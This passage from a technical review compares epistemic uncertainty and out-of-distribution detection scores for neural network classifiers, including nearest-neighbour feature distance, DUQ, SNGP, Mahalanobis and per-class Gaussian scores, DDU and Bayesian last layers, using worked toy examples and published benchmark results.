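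The margin can help predict which answers are wrong without distinguishing noisy data from a lack of data. In a region split evenly between two classes, a classifier will be wrong about half the time whether it has seen 10 examples there or 10,000, so a margin of 0 correctly indicates a high risk of error in both cases. *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* reports that softmax-based scores, including the margin, predict misclassifications very well in practice but have major theoretical drawbacks as measures of uncertainty.

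Recent experiments support the first half of that judgement, although they mostly test close relatives of the margin. Gogulapati (2026), in *ShiftGuard*, trained a network on CIFAR-10 and compared scores by how well they separated its mistakes from its correct answers. The AUROC was 0.923 for both the largest softmax score and the entropy, and 0.822 for the distance to the average features of the predicted class. Adding the distance to the two softmax scores lowered the AUROC to 0.881. The experiment used a single training run and only in-distribution images. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, also found softmax-type scores strongest at detecting misclassifications, for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. (The "margin-based" scores that did well there on OOD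 images similar to the training classes were the maximum logit and a related energy score, which are different quantities.)

In *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, Liang, Peng and Sun (2024) tested the logit gap, which Yann LeCun and colleagues had used in 1989 to reject doubtful handwritten characters. They ran an accurate ImageNet classifier on a mixture of ImageNet images and photographs of other classes, and accepted only its most confident predictions. When they ranked predictions by softmax scores and accepted very few, the error rate among those accepted rose almost to the rate for the whole mixture. This did not happen when they ranked predictions by the logit gap.

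Their result does not automatically carry over to the functional margin, because the way softmax scores rank inputs depends on the scale of the logits. Suppose the top logit exceeds the other two by 1 and 5 for the first input, and by 1.2 and 1.2 for the second. The functional margins are 0.460 and 0.436. Multiplying all logits by four changes no prediction, but the margins become 0.964 and 0.976, so the order reverses. The gap between the top two logits is larger for the second input at either scale.

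Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *One Score, Two Decisions*, distinguish whether the top answer is correct from whether any available answer is. They treat each candidate's score as the sum of a level shared by all candidates and a part specific to that candidate. The gap between the top two scores cancels the shared level. If that level is mostly noise, removing it helps show whether the top answer is correct. With Exomiser, a tool for diagnosing rare diseases, the top answer was correct in 13.3% of ultra-rare cases overall and in 29.0% of the tenth with the largest gap, though a perfect ranking would have reached 100% in that tenth. The top score alone gave no useful threshold.

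The level shared by all the logits can also be evidence that at least one candidate fits the input. The functional margin discards this level because it is a difference between logits. The logits (10, 8, 1) and (1, −1, −8) therefore have the same margin, even if only the first input resembles anything in the training set. Softmax also discards the shared level, because adding a constant to every logit leaves the scores unchanged. When Jiang and colleagues removed relevant documents from a collection of scientific abstracts, the gap between scores was the worst of three signals for detecting whether any relevant document remained.

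## The last-layer distance

The last-layer distance compares an input with individual training examples instead of with a decision boundary. For a network with feature extractor φ and training inputs x₁, …, x_n, Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz define the score at an input x as

min_i ‖φ(x_i) − φ(x)‖²,

the smallest squared distance between the features of x and those of any training example. Squaring does not change the ranking, so the examples below use the plain distance. A common variant, written r_k(x), is the distance to the k-th nearest training example.

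In the six-example data set, the nearest distance is high both in the gap between the classes and far from the data, as it should be.

| Query feature h | Nearest | Second nearest | Third nearest | Fourth nearest | Average over all six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

The nearest distance has an AUROC of 1 on the same six in-distribution and two OOD inputs for which the softmax scores were at chance level. This overstates how well the distance detects OOD inputs, because the six in-distribution inputs are training examples and each is its own nearest neighbour. With the second-nearest distance, the OOD input in the gap at 0 ties with all six training examples, and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

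The last-layer distance ignores the labels, which helps where classes overlap. In a region with 10,000 examples split evenly between classes, the functional margin is 0, but the nearest example is very close, so the distance is low. Epistemic uncertainty should also be low there.

### From distance to density

A ball around the input with radius r_k, the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour, holds k of the n training examples. Dividing k/n by the ball's volume estimates the density of the data. With a single feature, the ball is an interval of length 2r_k, so the estimate is k / (2n·r_k). For k = 1, the estimate is 0.083 at 0 and 0.028 at 6, but it is infinite at every training example because r_1 = 0 there.

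A larger k remedies this by making the estimate depend on more examples, but it also averages over a wider area. The fourth neighbour of the point 3 belongs to the other class, so the fourth-nearest distance is higher at 3 than in the gap at 0. *Optimal Recovery of Local Truth* gives the classical condition that k must grow with n, but more slowly than n, for the estimate to converge to the true density.

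In *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022) used validation to choose a k of 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. The exact value often matters little for detection. In *Back to the Basics*, Kuan and Mueller (2022) used the average distance to the k nearest neighbours as the score. Raising k from 5 to 100 barely changed most AUROCs, and the largest drop was 0.04.

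The density estimate is least reliable at the edge of the data, where accuracy matters most for OOD detection. At 2, the third-nearest distance is 1 and the estimated density is 0.25. At 3, where the examples are just as closely spaced but lie on one side only, the distance is 2 and the estimate is half as high. Zhao and Lai (2020) proved in *Analysis of KNN Density Estimation* that this kind of error can persist. If the data fill a bounded region with an unknown boundary, and the density does not fade to zero inside it, the average error shrinks at the best possible rate, but the largest error does not converge to zero.

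High dimension is a more serious obstacle. Sun and colleagues scale every feature vector to length 1, which places m-dimensional features on a sphere with m − 1 dimensions. Their estimate is then

k / (c·n·r_k^(m−1)),

where c is a constant. They cite a bound under which its expected error shrinks at the rate

(k/n)^(1/(m−1)) + √(1/k).

The first term of the bound comes from averaging over the ball and the second from having few neighbours. The CIFAR-10 network has 512 features and 50,000 training images, so with k = 50 the first term is 0.001^(1/511), or 0.987. Reducing it to 0.1 would require a k/n of 10⁻⁵¹¹. A term this large does not ensure that the estimated density is accurate, though 0.987 is not itself an error because the bound leaves out constants. Real features usually vary in far fewer directions than the layer has units, which may explain why the score works better than the bound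 suggests.

### The scale of the features

The last-layer distance depends on the units of each feature. The earlier input (3, 50) has a distance of 50, although its second feature has no effect on the softmax scores. If the network stored that feature on a scale a thousand times smaller, without changing its predictions, the distance would be 0.05.

The distance also depends on the length of the feature vectors. Familiar images tend to have longer vectors, so two of them can be far apart just because their vectors are long. Scaling all vectors to length 1 removes this effect. In one of Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, with the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution images, scaling reduced the share of missed OOD images by 61 percentage points. Kuan and Mueller use cosine distance, which depends only on direction and ranks neighbours in the same order as distance between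 the scaled vectors.

In the running example, dividing h by its length turns every positive feature into 1, so the point 6 coincides with the training examples of class B and its distance falls from 3 to 0. As an input to a ReLU network moves outward along a ray, its features eventually approach a fixed direction, so the scaled distance levels off instead of growing. Scaling therefore makes the score weaker for detecting the kind of extrapolation that Hein and colleagues studied, although it helps with unfamiliar photographs.

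### What the distance leaves out

The distance to the nearest training example is 0 at every training example, whether the region around it holds one example or a thousand. Duplicating all six training examples leaves the distance from the point 0 to its nearest example at 1, but reduces the distance to the third-nearest from 2 to 1. The distance to the k-th nearest example therefore changes with the amount of data if k stays fixed.

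It stops responding if k grows in proportion to the data. After the duplication, the sixth-nearest distance at 0 is 2, just as the third-nearest was before. The estimated density is also unchanged, at 0.125, because density measures a region's share of the data and not the number of examples in it. Sun and colleagues observed the same behaviour on ImageNet. They searched for neighbours among a random 1% of the training images, reduced k from 1,000 to 10, and obtained an AUROC of 0.906 instead of 0.909. For a detector this is a useful saving. For a measure of epistemic uncertainty it is a defect, since a hundred times as much evidence in every region leaves the score almost the same. (The network itself had trained on all the images in both cases.)

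Even with a fixed k, the distance responds weakly to additional data in high dimensions. The formula above implies that r_k shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/(m−1)). If the features spread over all 511 dimensions, a hundred times as much data would shorten the distance by 0.9%. With ten effective dimensions, it would shorten it by 37%. In a region with evenly split labels, the posterior standard deviation would fall by about 90% in both cases.

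The score also doesn't account for how fast the true function varies. The points 0 and 4 are both one unit from the nearest training example, but if the true rule has a single cut, the label at 4 is certain and the label at 0 is unknown.

A Gaussian process makes the missing assumption explicit. It is a probability distribution over functions, with a length scale ℓ that sets how far apart two inputs can be before their function values become nearly unrelated. With the standard bell-shaped kernel, one exact observation at distance r leaves a fraction

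1 − exp(−r²/ℓ²)

of the prior variance. At a distance of 1, the remaining fraction is 63% if ℓ = 1 and 1% if ℓ = 10. The same distance can therefore mean near-ignorance or near-certainty, and nothing in the nearest-neighbour formula determines which.

### Feature collapse

All of these calculations assume that unfamiliar inputs have unfamiliar features. The assumption fails when a network maps unfamiliar inputs to the features of familiar ones, which *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues, 2020) named feature collapse. The digits with the features of ankle boots in Pearce and colleagues' work are an example.

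Van Amersfoort and colleagues describe a simple problem that shows the cause. Each input has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, which both follow a standard normal distribution, and the label is the sign of x₁ apart from occasional noise. The best classifier uses x₁ alone, so a network doesn't need to keep x₂ to classify well. If its single last-layer feature is x₁, the input (1, 1000) has the feature value 1. In the running example, a training example has the same feature value, so the distance would be 0 even though x₂ is a thousand standard deviations from its mean.

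Whether a detector should flag this input depends on what x₂ means. An extreme x₂ matters if both inputs are medical measurements, but the network should ignore x₂ if it is the temperature on the surface of a distant planet. The training labels are the same in both cases, so the network can't learn from them whether x₂ matters. Discarding x₂ can also make classification easier, which is why van Amersfoort and colleagues expect some tension between accuracy and OOD detection.

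### Networks that preserve distance

One response is to limit how much a network may shrink or stretch distances. The usual condition, called bi-Lipschitz, is that for any two inputs x and x′

L₁·d(x, x′) ≤ ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ ≤ L₂·d(x, x′),

with 0 < L₁ < L₂ and d a distance between inputs. The lower bound rules out collapse, because different inputs must have different features. The upper bound prevents tiny changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

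Van Amersfoort and colleagues proposed deterministic uncertainty quantification (**DUQ**), which replaces the softmax layer with one centroid per class, a running average of that class's transformed features. The score for a class falls from 1 towards 0 as the input's features move away from that class's centroid. DUQ predicts the class with the highest score, and if all the scores are low, the input fits none of the classes. Unlike the last-layer distance, which is measured to individual examples, DUQ's distance is measured to a class centroid.

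To discourage collapse, DUQ adds a penalty to the training loss:

λ·(‖∇ₓ Σ_c K_c‖² − 1)².

Here K_c is the score of class c, and the gradient measures how quickly the sum of the scores changes with the input. The penalty applies whether the change is too fast or too slow. Penalizing only fast changes would not be enough, because a constant function would have no penalty even though it maps all inputs to the same output.

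van Amersfoort and colleagues call their own explanation of the penalty speculative. A gradient has one direction at each input, and the penalty does nothing for changes at right angles to it. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so at any given image the network could still ignore small changes in 3,071 independent directions.

**SNGP**, or spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process, limits how much each layer can change the distances between inputs. *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) uses residual networks, in which each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x. Suppose g stretches distances by a factor of at most α < 1. If two inputs are a distance D apart, their corrections differ by at most αD, so the block's outputs are between (1 − α)D and (1 + α)D apart. After b blocks, the limits are (1 − α)^b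 D and (1 + α)^b D. Spectral normalization keeps α below 1 by rescaling each weight matrix according to its largest stretching factor.

The guarantee can be loose. With eight blocks and α = 0.5, the network may shrink one distance to 0.4% of its original size and stretch another to about 26 times its original size. With α = 0.1, distances stay between 0.43 and 2.14 times their original size, but each block can then do little more than copy its input. The proof also requires features with as many dimensions as the input, whereas most classifiers reduce the dimension. Liu and colleagues therefore call strict preservation of distance "both impossible and likely undesirable" and aim for an approximate version.

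SNGP also replaces the final linear layer with an approximate Gaussian process, whose variance rises as features move away from the training data. On a two-dimensional toy problem, neither change was enough alone. Confidence stayed high far from the data when the network combined spectral normalization with an ordinary final layer, and also when it applied a Gaussian process to collapsed features.

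The theoretical case for this design assumes the worst about labels outside the region covered by the training data, since the data do not constrain them. If those labels are as unfavorable to the predictor as possible, the best prediction there gives every class the same probability. A model should therefore have a way to distinguish inputs inside the region from those outside it, which requires some notion of distance. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this is conservative. A network trained on trucks has some basis for a prediction about a pickup truck.

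Their formal definition of distance awareness uses the average distance to the training data, which can miss a gap. In the running example, the average is 2 at both 0 and 1, and 3 at the outermost training example. The distance to the nearest training example is better at detecting a gap in the middle of the data.

### Evidence for and against

The penalty in DUQ raised the AUROC from 0.861 to 0.927 when the network trained on CIFAR-10 and the OOD inputs were house numbers, while accuracy fell from 94.2% to 93.2%. An ordinary softmax network reached an AUROC of 0.906, so DUQ beat softmax here only with the penalty. But a penalty of the same strength lowered the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.932 when the network trained on clothing images and the OOD inputs were digits. Training with the penalty also took about five times as long as training a softmax network, or about as long as training an ensemble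 of five.

Liu and colleagues found that SNGP consistently outperformed other single-network methods in calibration and OOD detection. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) combined the same kind of constraint with a different approximation of the Gaussian process, and reported that it detected house numbers better than any other single-pass method. These results show that the complete methods work, but they don't establish that preserving distance is the reason. The original SNGP paper, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), left open whether the bi-Lipschitz condition is enough to explain such successes.

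In *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021) tested whether the resulting uncertainty predicts mistakes as images become less like the training data. They used CIFAR images with 15 kinds of corruption at five levels, and simulated driving scenes with changing daylight and rain. The table gives the AUROC for separating wrong predictions from correct ones. DDU, the method from *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, combines spectral normalization with a Gaussian density of the features.

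| Method | Corrupted CIFAR-10 | Corrupted CIFAR-100 | Driving scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy | 0.782 | 0.762 | 0.854 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.850 | 0.824 | 0.863 |
| SNGP | 0.833 | 0.788 | 0.853 |
| DUQ | 0.773 | did not converge | did not converge |
| DDU | 0.673 | 0.635 | 0.467 |

SNGP, whose uncertainty comes from its predictions, did better than softmax entropy on the CIFAR images and about as well on the driving scenes. DDU did worse than softmax entropy on both, and slightly worse than chance on the driving scenes. The test somewhat favours softmax, because some mistakes come from ambiguous images, which a purely epistemic score should not flag. That does not explain DDU's below-chance result, which means it tended to give correctly classified pixels more uncertainty than wrongly classified ones.

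If preserving distance produces good uncertainty estimates, stronger regularization should improve them, at least up to a point. Postels and colleagues varied the regularization strength for networks trained on digits and tested them on rotated digits. For DUQ, the correlation between the strength of the penalty and the quality of the uncertainty was −0.83. For a method that instead made the network reconstruct its input, it was 0.76. They suggest that the problem is how these methods measure the distance between inputs, which is pixel by pixel. A checkerboard shifted by one square differs from the original in every pixel, although the two look almost the same. A network that preserves pixel distances therefore does not necessarily preserve differences in content.

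*Discriminant Distance-Aware Representation on Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification Methods* (Zhang, Das and Kumar, 2024) raises a further objection. For normally distributed inputs, a smaller upper limit on stretching concentrates a network's outputs more tightly around their mean, which the paper interprets as more collapse. This argument is weaker for a score that only ranks inputs, because dividing all features by 100 concentrates them a hundredfold but leaves the order of the distances unchanged. The argument does show that an upper limit alone does not prevent collapse.

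DUQ also failed on CIFAR-100, which Postels and colleagues attributed to noisy centroids, since each class has only a few hundred images. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports a similar failure on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet and suggests that the gradient penalty may be the cause. Training succeeded with spectral normalization instead and careful tuning from a pretrained feature extractor, but these changes were made together, so the experiment does not isolate the cause.

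### Current uses

Distance-preserving networks remain in use. Valdenegro-Toro recommends DUQ and DDU as sources of high-quality epistemic uncertainty from a single network, a more favourable view than the results of Postels and colleagues support. The *probly* library implements both, and its main settings for DUQ match those of the original CIFAR-10 experiment. Protection against feature collapse also matters for methods that don't measure distance. *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles* (Steger, Knoll and colleagues, 2024) adds several final layers to one pretrained network and uses their disagreement as the measure of uncertainty. They report that retraining only those layers is enough if the pretrained network was already regularized against feature collapse.

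Plain neighbour distances are also common. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) measure the distance to the k-th nearest neighbour using logits instead of last-layer features, and call this distance a surrogate for epistemic uncertainty. They use at most 5,000 training examples. One of their new scores also reflects ambiguity, because it adds a term that is high when an input is about equally far from several classes.

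LOCUS, a method by Barreto, de Castro and colleagues (2026) in *Locus*, estimates an upper bound on an existing predictor's loss at each input and uses the distance only to set how pessimistic that bound is. A Bayesian model produces many plausible distributions of the loss, and LOCUS combines them more or less pessimistically depending on r₅₀(x), the distance to the 50th-nearest example, measured in standardized input variables or in a network's last-layer features. A setting γ controls the pessimism, with lower values giving higher bounds. It is 0.525 at the median radius of the reference data and 0.35 at the 90th percentile, and it approaches 0.15 for very distant inputs.

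LOCUS then adjusts the bounds on separate calibration data, so that the loss stays below the bound with a chosen probability, such as 90%. This guarantee holds even if the neighbour radius is a poor measure of ignorance, because the radius affects only which inputs get the higher bounds. But the guarantee holds only on average over inputs from the same distribution as the calibration data, so it does not cover OOD inputs. For OOD inputs, LOCUS relies on the Bayesian model and the radius to raise the bound.

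## The Gaussian covariance score

The last-layer distance needs the features of every training example. A Gaussian covariance score needs only a summary of them, usually the mean and the covariance matrix, which records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. Researchers use the name "Gaussian covariance score" for three different scores.

- The **regression variance** is the posterior variance of a Bayesian linear model's output, with the last-layer features as the model's inputs.
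- The **global Mahalanobis distance** is the distance from an input's features to the mean of all training features, measured relative to how much the training features vary in that direction.
- The **per-class Gaussian score** comes from fitting one Gaussian to each class. It is either the distance to the nearest class or the density of all the Gaussians together.

The "covariance" score of Tagasovska and Lopez-Paz is the regression variance. They describe it as Bayesian linear regression but don't give a formula, though the standard derivation is short.

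### The variance of a linear model

Let φ be the last-layer features with a constant 1 added, so that the model has an intercept. Bayesian linear regression assumes that the target is y = w·φ plus Gaussian noise with variance σ², and that each weight has a Gaussian prior with mean 0 and variance τ². With two classes, the targets can be −1 and 1. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is

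−(1/2σ²) Σ (y_i − w·φ_i)² − (1/2τ²) ‖w‖².

This expression is quadratic in w, so the posterior is Gaussian. The terms with two factors of w give its precision matrix, which is the inverse of the covariance:

A = (1/σ²) Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ + (1/τ²) I.

The model's output at a new input is w·φ, and its variance is

φᵀ A⁻¹ φ.

The labels y_i appear only in terms linear in w, so they affect the posterior's mean but not its covariance. The regression variance, like the last-layer distance, therefore does not depend on whether the labels in a region agree.

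In the six-example data set, φ = (1, h). The features sum to 0 and their squares sum to 28, so with σ² = τ² = 1 the matrix A has 7 and 29 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The score is

1/7 + h²/29,

which is 0.143 at 0, in the gap between the classes, and 0.453 at the training example at 3. The score is more than three times as high at a point with data as at one without, and it is the clearest case of this error among the scores considered here.

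This happens because the model fits a straight line. A small change in the slope moves the line three times as far at h = 3 as at h = 1, and doesn't move it at h = 0. Examples on both sides also help to fix the line's height in the middle. With targets of −1 and 1, the line passes through 0 at h = 0, and the low variance means this value is well determined. But a value of 0 is a tie between the classes, so the label can remain unknown even when the line's value is nearly certain.

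Without the intercept, the score would be h²/29, which is 0 in the gap because every line through the origin has the same value there.

### From variance to Mahalanobis distance

The regression variance has a simple form when the prior is so wide that the term I/τ² is negligible. Let μ be the mean of the n training features and S their covariance matrix,

S = (1/n) Σ (h_i − μ)(h_i − μ)ᵀ.

If we measure features from μ, the sum Σ φ_i φ_iᵀ splits into two blocks, n for the intercept and nS for the features. Inverting each block gives the variance

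(σ²/n) · (1 + D²), with D² = (h − μ)ᵀ S⁻¹ (h − μ).

D is the global Mahalanobis distance. With a wide prior, the two scores therefore always rank inputs in the same order.

In the running example, μ is 0 and S is 28/6, or 4.67, so D² is h²/4.67. It is 0 at the point 0 in the gap, 1.93 at the training example at 3 and 7.71 at 6. Both scores rank the point 0 as more familiar than all six training examples and the point 6 as less familiar than all six. Their AUROC is 0.5, the same as for the softmax scores, which rank 0 correctly and 6 incorrectly.

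There can easily be no training data near the mean of the training features. The average D² over any training set equals the number of features, so with 512 features a typical training image has a D² of about 512. An unfamiliar image whose features match the overall mean has a D² of 0. In the two-feature network that Ding and colleagues plotted, house-number images gathered near the origin. If the training classes surround that point evenly, those images would count as the most typical inputs under a global Gaussian.

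The Mahalanobis distance does not depend on the units of each feature, which is an advantage over the last-layer distance. If the second feature of the earlier input (3, 50) has a standard deviation of 0.1 in the training data, the value 50 is 500 standard deviations from the mean and adds 250,000 to D². Dividing this feature by 1,000 throughout the network's representation would also divide its standard deviation by 1,000, so D² would not change. The regression variance has this property only with a very wide prior. With τ² = 1 and six examples, the second feature adds 2,358 to the variance on the original scale and 0.0025 on the smaller one.

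### One Gaussian per class

A Gaussian for each class avoids placing the centre of the data between the classes. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) measures the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class mean,

min_c (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c),

with a single covariance matrix Σ for all classes. In the running example the class means are −2 and 2, and the variance within each class is 2/3. The table compares the three scores.

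| Query feature h | Regression variance | Global Mahalanobis distance, squared | Per-class distance, squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.143 | 0 | 6 |
| 1 | 0.177 | 0.21 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.453 | 1.93 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.384 | 7.71 | 24 |

Only the per-class distance is higher at both empty points than at every training example, so its AUROC is 1. This result depends on each class forming a single cluster. If class B had examples around both −6 and 6, its mean would lie in the empty space between them, and points near that mean would get a low distance, as they do with the global Gaussian.

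As *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) explains, the method borrows from linear discriminant analysis, which models each class as a Gaussian. When the classes share a covariance matrix Σ, their log densities all contain the same term, −½ hᵀΣ⁻¹h. Softmax cancels this term, leaving an expression that is linear in h, like the logits of a neural network. But the term helps determine how far an input lies from all the classes, so the per-class distance keeps information that the softmax scores discard.

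The survey reports that classifying images by the nearest Gaussian was about as accurate as softmax, or better, and cites this as support for the Gaussian assumption. This is weak support because accuracy depends only on which class is closest, while OOD detection depends on the shape of the distribution far from the class means.

*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports that classifying CIFAR-10 images with the Gaussians gave nearly the same accuracy as the same network's softmax layer (95.9% versus 96.0%) but worse calibration. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.1 percentage points with the Gaussians and 2.3 with the softmax layer. The two methods also differ in confidence in the running example, where the two fitted Gaussians give class B the probability 1 / (1 + exp(−6h)), which is 0.998 at h = 1, while the trained classifier gives 0.881.

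DDU therefore keeps the softmax scores for aleatoric uncertainty and uses the Gaussians only for epistemic uncertainty. Its score is the density of the mixture,

q(h) = Σ_c π_c N(h; μ_c, Σ_c),

where π_c is the share of training examples in class c, and a low density counts as uncertainty. In the running example, the density is 0.116 at 1, 0.115 at 3, 0.024 at 0 and 0.0000015 at 6. DDU estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class, which *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* reports as better for OOD detection than a shared one. It also omits some steps of the 2018 method, which combined distances from several layers and shifted each input slightly towards its nearest class before scoring it.

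### How the scores respond to more data

The precision matrix A is a sum, so it grows with the number of examples. Duplicating all six training examples changes its diagonal from 7 and 29 to 13 and 57, and the regression variance falls from 0.143 to 0.077 at input 0 and from 0.453 to 0.235 at input 3. The other two scores stay the same because their means and covariances are averages, which duplication doesn't change. In the formula (σ²/n)(1 + D²), only the factor 1/n reflects the amount of data.

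DDU's estimate is a slight exception because it divides by n − 1 instead of n. In the running example, duplication would reduce its estimated class variance from 1 to 0.8. With hundreds of examples per class, the effect is negligible.

The regression variance reflects the total amount of data, but not how much lies near a given input. Duplicating the data lowers the variance at 6 from 1.384 to 0.709, although the nearest example is still three units away. Adding a hundred examples at 3 lowers it to 0.126, well below the 0.393 at the training example at −3. Adding an example never increases the regression variance at any input, since each one adds information about the same line. This is correct if the output is linear in the features, but misleading if the function can change beyond the data.

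The per-class score can also move in the wrong direction. Suppose a researcher adds a thousand examples at 0, half in each class. The squared distance at 0 falls from 6 to 0.005, as it should, because that region is now well covered. But the squared distance at 3 rises from 1.5 to 322, even though the evidence there hasn't changed, because the example at 3 is now a rare member of its class. A density score measures how unusual an input is, so extra data in one region can make every other region look less familiar.

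### Ambiguous digits and growing training sets

The appropriate fall at 0 also occurs in real networks. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* combined Ambiguous-MNIST with an equal number of ordinary digits to make Dirty-MNIST. A detector trained on this set had to separate Dirty-MNIST test images from photographs of clothing.

| Network | AUROC, softmax entropy | AUROC, Gaussian density |
|---|---|---|
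| LeNet | 0.842 | 0.714 |
| VGG-16 | 0.840 | 0.890 |
| ResNet-18 with spectral normalization | 0.830 | 0.999 |

The softmax entropy was high for many ambiguous digits, so it did not reliably distinguish them from clothing. The Gaussian density in the ResNet did not have this problem because the training data included ambiguous digits. The density was less reliable in the other two networks, which the paper attributes to feature collapse. The networks also differ in architecture, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of spectral normalization.

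The paper also used the score to choose which images to label, starting with 20 labelled digits. The pool contained 1,000 ordinary digits and 60,000 ambiguous ones. When the Gaussian density chose the images, test accuracy reached 70% with 240 labels. With softmax entropy, accuracy peaked at about 50%, because it kept selecting ambiguous images from which the network learned little. The difference was smaller when the pool held only ordinary digits. The density then needed 160 labels to reach 90% accuracy, and softmax entropy needed 245. These experiments are good evidence that the density can separate missing data from noisy labels.

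In another experiment, new networks were trained on growing subsets of the data. The table gives averages over the test set, along with the mutual information from an ensemble of five networks trained on the same subsets.

| Training data | Softmax entropy | Log density | Mutual information of ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.741 | −2.7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.048 |
| 2% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.658 | −7.9 × 10¹³ | 0.045 |
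| 10% of Dirty-MNIST | 0.830 | −1,279 | 0.029 |
| 10% of CIFAR-10 | 0.319 | −1,715 | 0.457 |
| 20% of CIFAR-10 | 0.231 | −1,290 | 0.225 |
| 100% of CIFAR-10 | 0.275 | −325 | 0.048 |

The density rises with more data. This is consistent with the result for duplicated examples, because a larger subset contains new examples, which improve the estimate of the covariance. A ResNet-18 has 512 last-layer features, and 1% of Dirty-MNIST contains only about 120 images per class. So few images can't vary in all 512 directions, and the fitted Gaussian has almost no width in the directions where they don't vary. Any test image that differs from them in one of those directions gets an extremely low density. This probably explains the jump from −7.9 × 10¹³ to −1,279, since 10% of the data provides about 1,200 images per class.

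Retraining also changes the features. A network that has seen more images may place new images closer to the training clusters, which would reflect better knowledge, but it may also just scale its features differently. Halving all 512 features raises the log density by 512 × ln 2, or about 355, without changing how any two inputs rank. Log densities from different networks are therefore not directly comparable.

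The paper reports correlations of 0.81 on Dirty-MNIST and 0.96 on CIFAR-10 between the negative log density and the ensemble's mutual information. Each correlation comes from only three averages, one per subset. The correlations show that both quantities fall as the training set grows, but not that both are high for the same individual inputs.

Fixed features avoid both of the effects that retraining has on features. Krishnakumar and Sreevalsan-Nair (2026), in *Role-Based Effectiveness of an Epistemic Uncertainty Estimate in Training Models*, fit per-class Gaussians to 14 geometric measurements of laser-scanned points, such as how flat or vertical the surroundings are. They compute the score before training any network and use it as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, either as an extra input or as a weight in the training loss. Using the score improved segmentation and recovered rare classes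 that their basic network never predicted. In half of the configurations, it also improved the match between uncertainty and errors. The gain in segmentation does not establish that the score measures ignorance, because the score may help only as a useful combination of measurements that the basic network already receives.

### What a Bayesian last layer repairs

The regression variance can also correct a classifier's confidence instead of serving as a separate score. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, keep a trained network and replace only its final weights w with a Gaussian distribution centred on w. They obtain its covariance Σ from a Laplace approximation, which matches a Gaussian to the curvature of the log posterior at its peak. For two classes,

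Σ⁻¹ = Σ_i p_i(1 − p_i) φ_i φ_iᵀ + (1/τ²) I,

where p_i is the predicted probability at training example i. This is the precision matrix from linear regression with a weight of p_i(1 − p_i) on each example, so examples that the network classifies confidently count for little.

Averaging the prediction over this distribution gives approximately 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), with

z = w·φ / √(1 + (π/8) φᵀΣφ).

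Far from the data, the feature vector of a ReLU network grows in proportion to the distance. The numerator then grows at that rate, which is the cause of the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved. But the standard deviation √(φᵀΣφ) grows at the same rate, so the ratio levels off. More precisely, the numerator is at most ‖w‖·‖φ‖ in absolute value, and φᵀΣφ is at least λ‖φ‖², where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. Therefore

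|z| ≤ ‖w‖ / √(πλ/8),

which limits the confidence however far the input lies from the data. The sign of z is the same as before, so the predicted class never changes.

The running example has w = 2 and φ = h. With a prior variance of 6.15, w = 2 is the most probable weight given the six examples, and the posterior variance of w is 1.79.

| Query feature h | Ordinary confidence | Confidence with Bayesian last layer |
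|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.822 |
| 3 | 0.9975 | 0.902 |
| 6 | 0.999994 | 0.912 |
| Limit far from the data | 1 | 0.916 |

The correction removes the near-certainty at 6, but the confidence there is still higher than at any training example. The order of the points doesn't change, so the AUROC stays at 0.5. The limit also depends on how much data the model has. With a hundred examples at each training feature and the same w, the posterior variance would be so small that the limit would be within a hundred-millionth of 1.

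With more features, the correction can also change the order, because an unfamiliar input may vary in directions where the weights are poorly determined. Kristiadi and colleagues tested this on ordinary OOD images and on random noise images with every pixel multiplied by 2,000. The AUROC is for the largest softmax score.

| Training set and OOD images | OOD images, ordinary | OOD images, Bayesian | Scaled noise, ordinary | Scaled noise, Bayesian |
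|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, letters | 0.892 | 0.920 | 0.001 | 0.096 |
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 0.958 | 0.964 | 0.109 | 1.000 |
| SVHN, CIFAR-10 | 0.954 | 0.972 | 0.119 | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-100, house numbers | 0.788 | 0.804 | 0.028 | 0.999 |

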